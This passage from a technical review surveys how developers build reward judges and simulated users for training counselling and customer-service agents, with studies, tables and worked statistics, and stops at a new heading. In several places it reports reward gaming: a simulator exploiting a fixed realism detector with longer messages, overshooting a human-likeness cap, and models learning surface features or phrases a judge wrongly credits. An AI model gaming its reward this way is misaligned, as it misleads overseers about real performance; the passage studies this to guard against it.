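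The way Min and colleagues made the pairs probably explains much of this. A block about a refund looks nothing like a block about checking someone's identity, so ComplianceScorer could separate them by topic and never had to distinguish a careful identity check from a careless one. Its input also left out the earlier conversation, so it couldn't detect an agent taking the right step at the wrong time. On the drinking line, a scorer built this way would detect talk about driving, but not whether the counsellor had asked in a way that invited an honest answer.

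Harder pairs need rejected examples that differ from the good ones in only one respect. The drinking line already has some, because the team told a strong model to skip one or two items in 30 of the calls. If these were paired with complete calls about the same caller, the two calls in each pair would differ more in the missing items than in topic.

Later work on customer service also no longer assumes that the human operator was right. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 replies from human operators on a referral programme's support line. Their software could verify only 75% of the claims from the documents and records available to the automated agent. Many of the others may well have been true, since operators could see customer records that the agent couldn't, but an agent that imitated these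 replies would learn to state facts it had no way of knowing.

They therefore rewarded the agent with a formula built around *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*), where *p* is the share of the agent's claims that the evidence it looked up supports, and *c* is roughly the share of the operator's verified claims that the agent's answer covers. An answer with 90% of its claims supported that covers half of the operator's points gets 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. An answer that covers everything but has no supported claims gets zero. When they rewarded coverage alone, an automatic check found unsupported claims or broken rules in 77% of the agent's text answers.

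Expert support-quality assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers to find its typical mistakes. The team turned their findings into 14 yes/no checks, such as whether the agent had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The team kept the ten checks that flagged more than 5% of the agent's dialogues and flagged the agent significantly more often than the operators. Replacing a general score for following the rules with these checks cut the share of flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1% and raised the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need from 60.5% to 70.5%.

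This is among the best evidence that a modest amount of expert review can produce a reward that works with real customers. In a randomized live test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours. The older bot is a weak baseline, so an earlier nine-day trial is a better test of the reward. In that trial, a version of the same model trained only to imitate a stronger model's answers closed 82.2% of conversations, with critical errors in 3.1% of those that experts reviewed. The version trained on the reward closed 84.4%, with critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed conversations.

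In regulated industries, developers can also base the steps on the law. *CXBench* (2026) does this for 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and insurance, and separately counts agents that reached the right outcome but skipped a step that regulations require.

### Prompting a general model with the scoring guide

A judge doesn't need fitting because it scores each item using only the guide and the transcript. Developers use the expert scores to choose between judges and prompts, to find items the judge can't score, and to measure whether it is too lenient or too strict. A few dozen conversations can be enough for this. If the experts change their minds about an item, the team edits the prompt instead of collecting new preferences.

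Pillai and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on real therapy. They compared model scores with 1,800 expert judgments from the 30 sessions that supervisors had rated on the 60-item psychosis scale. They ran three fairly small language models and varied how many items a model scored at once, from all 60 down to ten separate groups of six. They also had the model either give a score and then justify it, or copy out the relevant passages and compare them with the item before scoring.

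The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet items. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | All 60 items, score first | All 60 items, evidence first | Groups of six, score first | Groups of six, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

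Finding evidence before scoring made almost no difference for Qwen on its own, but combining it with splitting the guide into smaller groups of items raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72. The larger Gemma gained a lot from finding evidence first and little or nothing from smaller groups. The smallest model did best with neither change. In a third procedure, a second copy of the model criticized the scores and the first revised them. This helped the larger Gemma when it scored all 60 items at once and hurt Qwen when it scored groups of six. No procedure worked best for every model, so a team has to try the options on its own judge with its own scored conversations.

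Pillai and colleagues preferred Qwen with groups of six and evidence first. Its kappa with the experts was 0.46, clearly below the 0.71 between experts. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because they used the same 30 sessions to choose among 45 combinations of model and procedure and to report the winner's result. The judge was fairly stable, with 90% of its item scores unchanged over three runs.

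Balanced accuracy also varied widely around the average. It was 0.87 for social skills training but only 0.55 for guided discovery, 0.54 for asking for feedback and 0.53 for collaboration, barely better than guessing. TherapyGym's human raters also agreed poorly on guided discovery, among other skills. On such items, a model in training may learn to produce some surface feature that the judge happens to reward, so it seems better to leave them out of the automatic score and have experts check them in a sample.

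They then ran the judge on 102 sessions from a separate randomized trial, in which one therapist gave CBT to 13 patients and supportive conversation to nine others. As expected, the judge scored the CBT sessions higher on all five groups of items that cover specific CBT techniques. Four of the differences were statistically significant, and guided discovery was again the exception. Because the same therapist gave both treatments, the judge can't have been recognizing a therapist's style. But a reward model has a much harder task than telling CBT from supportive conversation. During training, it has to rank several attempts at the same session by the same model. Nobody has rated the trial sessions, so they can't show how well the judge would do that.

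Customer-service developers already use prompted judges as rewards. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, had experts score 200 instances on the same scales as their judge. The rank correlation between the experts' and the judge's scores was 0.89 for following the service policy and 0.87 for dialogue quality. They then trained a model using the judge's scores and extra scoring guides that a language model wrote for each case. In live tests, the trained model resolved on average 23.67% more issues than the company's existing one. Its large lead over GPT-5.2 on their own benchmark is weaker evidence, because the best version started from the same proprietary model that did most of the judging.

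*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) has a judge rate whether every turn violates, partly follows or fully follows principles that encode expert knowledge. But the simulated customer scores the conversation as a whole, so the same model both plays the customer and grades the agent.

### Rewarding an expert's choice of strategy

Motivational interviewing researchers have long labelled counsellors' replies by type, such as an open question, a reflection or a piece of advice. Developers could also base rewards on these labels, by checking whether the model chose the same type of reply as a skilled counsellor did at that point rather than judging whether the reply was good.

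In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used 110 demonstration sessions in which annotators had labelled each counsellor reply with one of eight strategies. They trained a small model to write a short private note before each reply. In the note, the model assesses the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and picks a strategy. A larger language model then writes the reply from the note.

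Real counsellors don't leave such notes, so the team had a language model invent them. It saw the conversation, the counsellor's actual reply and the strategy label, and worked backwards to a note that could have led to that reply. The team kept a note if a reply written from it came closer to the counsellor's than a reply written without it, and otherwise had the model revise it. This turned 2,322 counsellor replies into 31,444 notes. The small model first imitated the notes and then trained with GRPO on a reward with three parts:

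- 1 point if the new note has the required structure.
- Up to 1 point for matching the invented note, with one sixth for the strategy and one sixth for each of the five assessments of the client.
- Up to 1 point from a general reward model for sounding reasonable.

The human label therefore accounts for at most a sixth of a point out of three. The other five matches are between the note and a language model's guesses about the client. Three counselling experts checked 60 of these guesses and judged 71% to 79% of them accurate, depending on the component.

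On held-out sessions, the finished system picked the same strategy as the real counsellor 43% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the system's replies, simulated clients came to want change in 47% of sessions, compared with 32% for GPT-4o with only a basic prompt. Most of that gain may not come from the reward. On the four global scores for motivational interviewing, which use a five-point scale, reinforcement learning added 0.01 to 0.11 points to what imitation had achieved. Yang and colleagues describe these global scores as comparable to human counsellors' in high-quality sessions, but the system's empathy score was 3.1, about halfway between the 2.0 of low-quality human sessions and the 4.2 of high-quality ones.

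Rewarding replies that match the recorded counsellor's type of response is attractive where labelled sessions already exist, because it needs no new expert scoring and gives credit for each reply. But a competent counsellor could often ask a question where the recorded one reflected, and this method would penalise that. It also gives a reflection that misunderstands the client the same credit as an accurate one. And because the labels exist only for recorded conversations, there is no expert choice to match once a simulated caller says something new.

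Stoianov and colleagues found evidence that resembling an expert can be the wrong target. They trained one version of their support agent with an extra reward for matching templates of how operators answer. In 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a judge calibrated on human annotations preferred this version's answers to those of the final version. But with real customers, the template-trained version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the final version.

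### Reward models on long counselling dialogues

A team choosing between a preference model and a judge can use *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) to compare how existing ones do on counselling. The test draws on 118 CBT cases of six sessions each, taken from published examples, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. Each question gives a summary of the treatment so far, the latest turns and some possible replies. One reply is the counsellor's from the original case. Language models wrote the others, with instructions to make subtle mistakes that therapy clients have complained about, such as not listening. Three CBT practitioners read 200 pairs and picked the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

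The best overall of 16 reward models was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on preferences. It picked the counsellor's reply 86% of the time from two candidates and 67% of the time from five. The best judge, a prompted DeepSeek model, picked it 78% of the time from two and 73% from five. The judge did better with five candidates, and choosing from a larger set is closer to what happens when training compares several rollouts.

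The Llama model picks the right reply from a pair 86% of the time and from a set of five 67% of the time. Picking from five requires getting four comparisons right, which the model would do only about 56% of the time if its errors were independent. Zhou and colleagues take the drop between pairs and sets of five as a sign that reward models can't keep their preferences consistent, but the drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. The lower accuracy still matters for training, since every additional rollout is another chance for a bad one to get the highest score.

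The models detected blatant faults, such as judging or belittling the client, more reliably than gradual harm, such as replies that would leave a client with less hope or motivation. They were also less accurate on setting an agenda and defining goals, at about 65%, than on summarizing and homework, at over 76%. The Llama model's average accuracy rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones.

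Some popular ways to improve a judge made it worse. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for all three judges tested, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on sets of five by 5 to 15 points. Giving the judge relevant reference material on CBT was the only change that helped every time, by 2 to 8 points. The step-by-step result seems to conflict with the benefit of finding evidence first, but the tasks differ. Having to quote the passage where the therapist set an agenda gives the judge something definite to look for, whereas reasoning freely about which reply is better can lead it to justify either one.

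A language model wrote all the wrong replies in the test, so a reward model may do well or badly by recognizing text from a language model. The test also covers only single replies, so it can't show whether a reward model would detect that a counsellor never asked about safety during the whole call.

With 120 scored calls, the drinking line should probably start with a judge that scores each of the five items separately and quotes its evidence. The team can compare prompts on 80 calls and hold out the other 40 to test the best one. Preference pairs become more useful later, if the experts find that calls with identical item scores still differ in ways they care about.

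### Correcting a judge's average

The 120 calls came from four chatbots, and the team deliberately included bad ones. The judge's error rate on them therefore may not hold for calls by the model in training. To find out how often that model really asks about safety, the experts have to score a random sample of its own calls. A few dozen calls give only a rough answer, while the judge can score a thousand but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. It takes the judge's average over the many unlabelled calls and subtracts the judge's average error on the few labelled ones:

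estimate = judge's average on unlabelled calls − average of (judge − expert) on labelled calls

The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*), where *s*² is the variance of the judge's errors on the *n* labelled calls and *t*² is the variance of its answers on the *N* unlabelled ones.

Suppose the judge finds the safety question in 70% of 1,000 unlabelled calls. Experts then score another 40 calls. The judge wrongly marks the question as present in 8 of these and as absent in 2, so it overstates the rate by (8 − 2)/40, or 15 points, and the corrected estimate is 55%. The variance of the judge's errors is 10/40 − 0.15², or 0.2275. Dividing this by 40 gives 0.0057, and the 1,000 unlabelled calls add only 0.0002. The variance of the estimate is therefore about 0.0059, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way.

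An estimate of 55% from the 40 expert labels alone would also have a margin of 15 points, so the judge's thousand scores have not narrowed it. Ten thousand would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's errors on the 40 calls. If the judge's only mistakes had been 3 false yeses, the estimate would be 62.5% with a margin of 9 points. Getting that margin from expert labels alone would take about 120 labels, so this judge would save about 80 readings, or 20 hours of expert time.

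A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the judge gets, relying more on the expert labels when the judge is poor. In the first example, if the judge had marked 28 of the 40 labelled calls as yes, the best weight would be about a half and the margin 13 points. The thousand scored calls still help only a little, but this is much safer than using the judge's raw average, which would give a wrong estimate of 70% with a margin of only 3 points. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals from raw averages never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased.

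The team also has to measure the correction again for each version of the model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to two models put the worse model ahead with high confidence. Comparing a model before and after training carries the same risk. The model may learn a phrase that the judge mistakes for a safety question, and a correction measured before training would miss that error.

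*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it afterwards, whereas most earlier work tried to build a better judge. This works for measuring a model but not for training it, because the correction applies to averages and training needs a score for each rollout. The judge that Pillai and colleagues preferred needed a correction of only one point to its average over the unrated sessions, while the smallest model scored about 18 points too high. The preferred judge's correction was small because its false yeses and false noes mostly cancelled out, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.46.

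Suppose the judge wrongly credits one of four rollouts with asking about safety. Subtracting 15 points from all four scores doesn't change the differences between them, so GRPO reinforces the error just as strongly as before.

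## Building a simulated user and checking it against real people

The reward model scores each practice call, but a simulated caller produces one side of the conversation. If the caller brings up the drunk driving unprompted, the model being trained can pass the safety item without learning to raise the subject. If the caller warms to any reply, the model being trained earns no extra reward for listening well. Developers guard against these problems by building the caller from parts they can control and then comparing it with real people.

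### The parts of a simulated user

Taking a simulated user's profile from a real person is safer than having a language model invent one. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 83 profiles from conversations between real smokers and an automated counsellor. Each profile covers the smoker's background, reasons for changing, barriers to changing, and next steps they might accept.

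Some of these facts should come out only after the right question. The simplest method is to put the whole profile in the prompt and tell the language model to hold certain facts back, as the line about drinking does for the 41-year-old. Zhu and colleagues found that this gave them little control over which facts came out and when. In their simulator, Evoke-Sim, the prompt starts with only the background. Before each reply, a language model classifies what the counsellor is asking for and how it is behaving, and fixed rules then add at most one new fact to the prompt. If the counsellor asks for three or more kinds of information at once, the rules add nothing. If it confronts the client, the client refuses to answer or argues for carrying on smoking.

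A language model can't leak a fact that isn't in its prompt, so the line about drinking should probably leave out the drunk driving until the counsellor asks about danger. That makes the classifier the weak point. If it misses a good but unusual question, the simulated caller may answer that nothing of the kind has happened, and the counsellor gets no credit for asking.

Callers also change during a call, so the simulator needs a hidden state that it updates every turn, such as mood, trust or readiness to change. Evoke-Sim keeps a score that rises when the client speaks in favour of change and falls when the client speaks against it. Once the score over the last ten turns reaches three, the client becomes willing to discuss next steps.

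This state has to follow from the conversation so far. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with labeling finished conversations (e.g. "the user ended up frustrated") and fine-tuning a simulator to reproduce the user's turns given the label. The users in the records may have become frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful, but a simulator that receives the label in advance will produce angry replies even to an agent that answers perfectly.

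In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, a shopping agent can recommend either of two items, one that sells 80% of the time and one that sells 20%. The old agent recommended each half the time, so half of the recorded users bought something. If half of the simulated users are then labeled "will buy" and half "won't buy", half of them buy whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always picks the better item should sell 80% of the time, but in simulation it still sells 50%. Such a simulator would be useless for training, because the outcome no longer depends on what the agent does. The researchers suggest giving the simulator only what is true before the conversation starts, such as the user's initial mood and how quickly they lose patience, and letting frustration develop during the conversation.

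The last part is a set of rules for ending the conversation, without which the model would have unlimited chances to recover from a bad start. Evoke-Sim's client leaves if the counsellor hasn't drawn out at least one reason for change and one barrier within ten client turns, if the counsellor keeps asking for a commitment too early, or if the client's arguments against change come to dominate. These rules assume a particular theory of good counselling, so the client leaves even a counsellor that would have succeeded by another method. Callers to the drinking line get only five turns, so a simulated caller would need a quicker rule, such as hanging up after being lectured twice.

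### A simulated client for motivational interviewing

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these parts. Its client profiles include a reason that could move the client to change, beliefs that stand in the way, the plans the client would accept, and a receptivity score from 1 to 5. The client starts by denying the problem, may come to acknowledge it while still hesitating, and may then begin to plan.

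After each counsellor reply, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the state. The client stops denying the problem only if the counsellor has mentioned the client's own reason for changing, and stops hesitating only once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs in the profile. When the two have discussed a plan the client would accept, the session ends.
2. It picks an action that suits the new state, such as denying, blaming someone else, giving information or hesitating.
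3. If the action needs a fact, it selects one from the profile.
4. A language model writes the reply from the state, the action and the fact.

The second step provides most of the restraint on the language model, which otherwise tends to cooperate. Yang and colleagues have the model estimate how likely each action is at this point in the conversation, then average that estimate with how often clients in the same state, with the same receptivity, took that action in recorded sessions. If the model gives denial a 10% chance and the records show 40%, the simulator picks denial 25% of the time. When it does, the language model has to write a denial, even if it would rarely have produced one unprompted.

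The frequencies come from 86 sessions in a public collection of counselling videos. GPT-4 labelled the clients' states and actions, and two people who checked the labels agreed with 87% of the states and 85% of the actions. The videos are demonstrations with actors, so the frequencies describe how actors think clients resist, which is a more serious problem than the labelling errors. No client in the collection slips back from hesitating to denying, and the standard version of the simulator doesn't allow it either.

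In the evaluation, the same automated counsellor talked to clients from five simulators, three times for each of the 86 profiles. The table compares the full simulator with the most resistant of the four alternatives, a prompt containing the profile and descriptions of the possible actions.

| | Prompt with profile and actions | Full simulator | Acted sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average receptivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
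| Clients motivated by turn 20 | 94% | 69% | 48% |
| Average turns until motivated | 9.9 | 18.6 | 27.6 |

The full simulator comes closest to the acted sessions on every row, though its clients still give in too soon. Some of the resemblance arises because its action frequencies were taken from those same sessions. Four co-authors with training or experience in counselling also rated realism for six clients, giving the full simulator 3.2 out of 5, the prompt 2.5 and the acted sessions 4.7.

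The most useful test for training purposes checked whether developers could set how difficult the client is. Yang and colleagues generated four clients at low, medium and high receptivity (1, 3 and 5), and experts rated the results without a formula. The full simulator's clients averaged 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3, while the prompted clients averaged 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0. Telling the language model to play an unreceptive client therefore had essentially no effect. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is old, but much newer models are also too accommodating.

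### Prompting, fine-tuning and rewarding realism

All of these methods use a language model trained to be a helpful assistant. Developers can also change the model itself, by fine-tuning it on what real users wrote or by rewarding it when a detector fails to distinguish its writing from a person's.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared all three on 2,000 tasks from real chatbot conversations. They measured how much of the task each simulator conveyed, and counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors classified its user turns as human. A usable conversation had to be natural, convey at least 80% of the task, end properly, and avoid basic faults such as copying the instructions.

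| Simulator | Share of task conveyed | Natural | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned on user turns | 64% | 50% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76% | 68% | 28% |
| The same, then rewarded with a fixed detector | 89% | 11% | 8% |
| The same, then rewarded with a retrained detector | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| Real users | 96% | 100% | 80% |

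Prompted simulators need no data and keep to the task, but their messages are too polished and reveal too much too soon. Two other prompted models revealed 70% to 77% of the task in their first message, compared with 56% for real users. Fine-tuned simulators sound more like people but wander off topic or stop before giving all the information they were meant to give. Leaving out information may be the worse failing when testing a protocol, because a good safety question will look useless if the simulated caller forgets about the drunk driving.

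A simulator can exploit a fixed detector without becoming more realistic. Gul and colleagues trained a small model once to tell real user turns from simulated ones, then used it as the realism reward. In early runs, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. It ended up natural in only 11% of conversations, compared with 42% for a simulator trained without a realism reward. Using prompted judges to provide the reward worked little better, with 14% or 25% of conversations natural depending on the prompt.

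The remedy was to retrain the detector every 25 steps, half on the simulator's latest conversations and half on older ones, so that a new trick stops working soon after the simulator finds it. This made the simulator much more usable by the overall measure, but that measure is lenient because a conversation only has to fool one of three detectors. Reinforcement learning also made the simulator easier for a specialist detector to recognise. A detector trained specifically on the finished simulator gave its conversations an average 9% chance of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning.

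### Three simulators trained with reinforcement or preferences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did use a prompted judge, with some success. Their method, Turing-RL, starts from an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real users' replies. A much larger model then sees a person's past messages, the current conversation, and two possible next replies, one real and one simulated. It rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the real one, where 4 means that it can't tell and 7 means that it is sure the simulated reply is real. GRPO compares four simulated replies at a time on this reward:

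reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 keeps a simulator from gaining by seeming more human than the actual human, which Wang and colleagues had seen happen in preliminary runs. A rating of 4 earns 0.5, and any rating of 5 or higher earns 0.67.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from such pairs. In chat conversations, people picked the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the model after fine-tuning alone. On Reddit the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect simulator would get 50%, because people would be guessing, so the fine-tuned model was already close to that target on chat. The margin of error was about 5 points, so 57% suggests that Turing-RL overshot the target and that the cap didn't entirely prevent overshooting.

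People were also not very good at spotting the real reply, and a different language model was usually at least as good as they were. Nobody tried a detector trained on Turing-RL's own output, which is the test that most simulators fail. The reward also scores one reply at a time, so a simulated caller could sound human in every message and still reveal everything in the first.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built *DIAL*, which scores whole conversations, for Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They had up to 160,000 real sessions for fine-tuning, more than most teams have. Fine-tuning alone made the simulated users about as difficult as real ones. Chatbots made identifiable mistakes in 3.1% to 3.3% of their messages to fine-tuned simulators and 3.0% of their messages to real users, but in only 1.0% to 2.5% of those to prompted simulators. But the fine-tuned simulators repeated themselves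 more than real users did. In a session, 73% of word pairs were distinct for the simulator with the most data, compared with 86% for real users.

To fix this, DIAL repeats a cycle three times:

1. The team trains a new detector on real sessions and the current simulator's sessions. It estimates after every user message how likely the user is to be real.
2. Each message earns a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds of "real". A message that moves the estimate from 50% to 73% earns about 1.
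3. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The team keeps pairs in which one alternative makes the user look more real and the other less.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, makes the better alternatives more likely.

The detector only supplies a fixed set of pairs in each round, so the simulator doesn't get thousands of steps to find the detector's weaknesses. The proportion of distinct word pairs rose to 0.84. More importantly, the simulator became better at predicting which chatbots would do badly. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between their mistake rates with simulated users and with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds. It was 0.78 after the third, but with only 14 chatbots that is no real difference.

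This is the best evidence for any of the three that realism helps with something practical, although a language model counted the mistakes and no people rated the simulated users. The detector was near guessing on the first message, with about 53% accuracy. But for two of the trained versions, its accuracy was 74% and 76.5% over the whole conversation and close to 90% by the 25th turn, so the claim that it ended up near guessing is too strong. Artefacts evidently accumulate, so simulating long therapy sessions needs more care than simulating ten-turn calls.

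*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) relies less on detection. It trained simulators with four and nine billion parameters on 21 million examples of people's messages, and then on 2,155 conversations in which users had also written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulators learned from these conversations to write a private thought before each message. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once.

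One of the 24 tasks trains the simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. Phan and colleagues used a language model to identify 13 patterns in the users' messages and notes, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements after the work has begun, and not answering a clarifying question. The simulator plays a customer with one of these patterns. Showing the pattern counts for 40% of the reward, good timing for 30%, naturalness for 20%, and agreement with the facts of the case for 10%. The reward halves if the simulator describes the pattern instead of acting it out. A team with a protocol to train would want to change those weights, because a simulator that is convincingly difficult but contradicts the facts of the case loses only 10% of the reward.

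On a benchmark that compares simulated users with records of real ones, the larger MIMESIS model scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best prompted model. The biggest gains were in how the simulated users revealed information and paced the conversation, where prompting is weakest. Agents trained with the MIMESIS model as the user also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine other simulators, but that comparison did not include real people.

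A team with no real calls to learn from, like the drinking line's, can't follow any of these methods in full. It would have to prompt a model or start from a released simulator, and add the explicit states and disclosure rules to it.

### Comparing simulated users with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison of simulated users with real people. They gave the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench to 451 people and 31 simulators, and had both groups talk to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

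The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". The simulated customers state everything the agent needs at the start, stay polite, and quietly try another approach when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also got angry and asked why the agent couldn't just waive a fee.

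Success rates were lower with all four models fine-tuned to imitate users than with real people, probably because the models couldn't follow the task instructions. A success rate that matches people's therefore doesn't show that a simulator behaves like a person, because the simulator could be too cooperative on some tasks and incoherent on others.

Phan and colleagues show an even larger gap, with success rates of 82% to 84% with leading prompted simulators and 63.6% with people. But they used GPT-5.5 as the agent, and their human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If they reused that figure, some of the gap comes from the better agent.

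Zhou and colleagues also combined six measures of resemblance, including message style, disclosure, reaction to errors and agreement on ratings, into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that used the findings to tell a model what it was doing wrong moved some habits closer to people's but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

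The same people rated the conversations afterwards, and so did GPT-5.1. Differences between their ratings matter if the simulated user also supplies part of the reward. GPT-5.1 gave much higher scores than people did for how human the agent seemed (by 1.11 points) and for willingness to use it again (by 0.83 points), both on short scales. Its scores for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower. An agent trained on such ratings would earn little reward for fixing what irritates people, because the simulated customer's ratings showed little irritation.

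τ-bench's own check of the final database did no better at capturing what people thought. People considered 71% of the conversations it failed to be successful, and a third of those it passed to be failures or only partly successful. (They may not have known the store's policy, so some of that disagreement is theirs.)

The participants were paid to play customers from written instructions and had no money of their own at stake. Customers who had really lost a refund might well be less patient, so the true gap could be wider than 14 points.

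*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how results depend on the choice of simulator and the choice of people. GPT-4o, acting as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference is as large as many improvements developers would like to claim for their agent.

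They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averages 50% by design. Their calibration error is the average gap between the human and simulated success rates across the levels.

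| US participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulator gets the average almost exactly right for the first group but is more than ten points too optimistic for the second. Among people over 55, the agent's success rate was 52% in the first group and 33% in the second, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the fit was about as poor for Indian participants as for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with Kenyans and Nigerians in between.

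The simulated user also underestimated people's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where it never succeeded, people succeeded 31% of the time, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39% of the time. Part of the first gap is an artefact of selecting tasks by the same five runs used to measure the simulated user's success. If its true success rate on a task is 15%, it has a 44% chance of failing all five runs. This can't explain the difference between dialect groups, because both groups did the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results.

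*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict what people will do, using data from four health-coaching studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. The smoking studies each had roughly 1,700 to 2,400 real records of a user's state, what the coach did, how much effort the user then made, and the user's next state. Five language models predicted the user's effort and next state from the starting state and the coach's action. Albers and colleagues then trained a coach on these predictions and tested it in a simulation built from the real records.

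The predictions were better than the baselines and about as good as those of human raters who did the same exercise, but clearly worse than real data. The exercise didn't include free conversation, so the result isn't evidence about style or disclosure. But if people can't predict users' behaviour from a description any better than a language model can, an expert rater's feeling that a simulated caller is realistic is weak evidence that real callers would respond the same way. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made a fairly large difference. Adding a few real examples was the only change that generally helped.

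### What to measure before training starts

Most of these checks need only simulated calls, but two or three need real people. Those checks are worth some of the budget before the model starts learning from the simulator.

- How often hidden facts come out when the counsellor never asks. Every leak lets the model pass an item or find out about a danger without learning the question.
- How often they come out when the counsellor asks well, in many different wordings. If only one phrasing works, the model will learn that phrasing.
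- Whether the caller contradicts the profile, especially late in the call. The model can't learn to follow up an answer that changes two turns later.
- Whether good counselling gets a better response than bad. Zhu and colleagues tried Evoke-Sim with a counsellor that deliberately broke the rules of motivational interviewing and with two that followed them. The drinking line already has strong models that skip particular items. If callers respond to them in the same way as to a complete call, the simulator adds nothing to the reward.
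- Message length, politeness, pushback and the timing of disclosures, next to real conversations if the team can get any. These differences are cheap to count, and they show what makes the simulator too easy.
- Whether a newly trained detector can recognise whole simulated conversations. It should be a different one from any used to train the simulator, which may have learned to fool that one in particular.
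- How much scores change with a second simulator from another model family, and with reworded prompts. If the untrained model's score moves by 9 points, a gain of 5 after training with one simulator means little. The second simulator should also stay out of training, as a later test.
- Success with people on the same profiles, separately for easy and difficult ones. An average can look right when the simulator is too easy on some profiles and too hard on others. If people succeed about 64% of the time, it takes some 45 calls for a gap of 14 points to exceed the 95% margin, and about 110 for a gap of 9.
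- The same comparison for each large group of expected callers. Otherwise the model may improve for the callers whom the simulator resembles while the team has no way of noticing that others are doing worse.
- Ratings from the people who took those calls, next to the simulated caller's ratings of the same transcripts. If the simulated caller is pleased with calls that annoyed people, its ratings shouldn't be part of the reward.

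## Turning simulated conversations into a training signal

The drinking line now has a reward model and a simulated caller, but to train the counsellor, developers still have to turn each simulated call into a number or a preference that a training algorithm can use. They can have the reward model score the transcript, use the simulated caller's mood as the score, estimate how each reply affected the rest of the call, or sort calls into better and worse pairs. This choice determines which of the counsellor's words get credit or blame for how a call goes.

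### Scoring the transcript or the caller's mood

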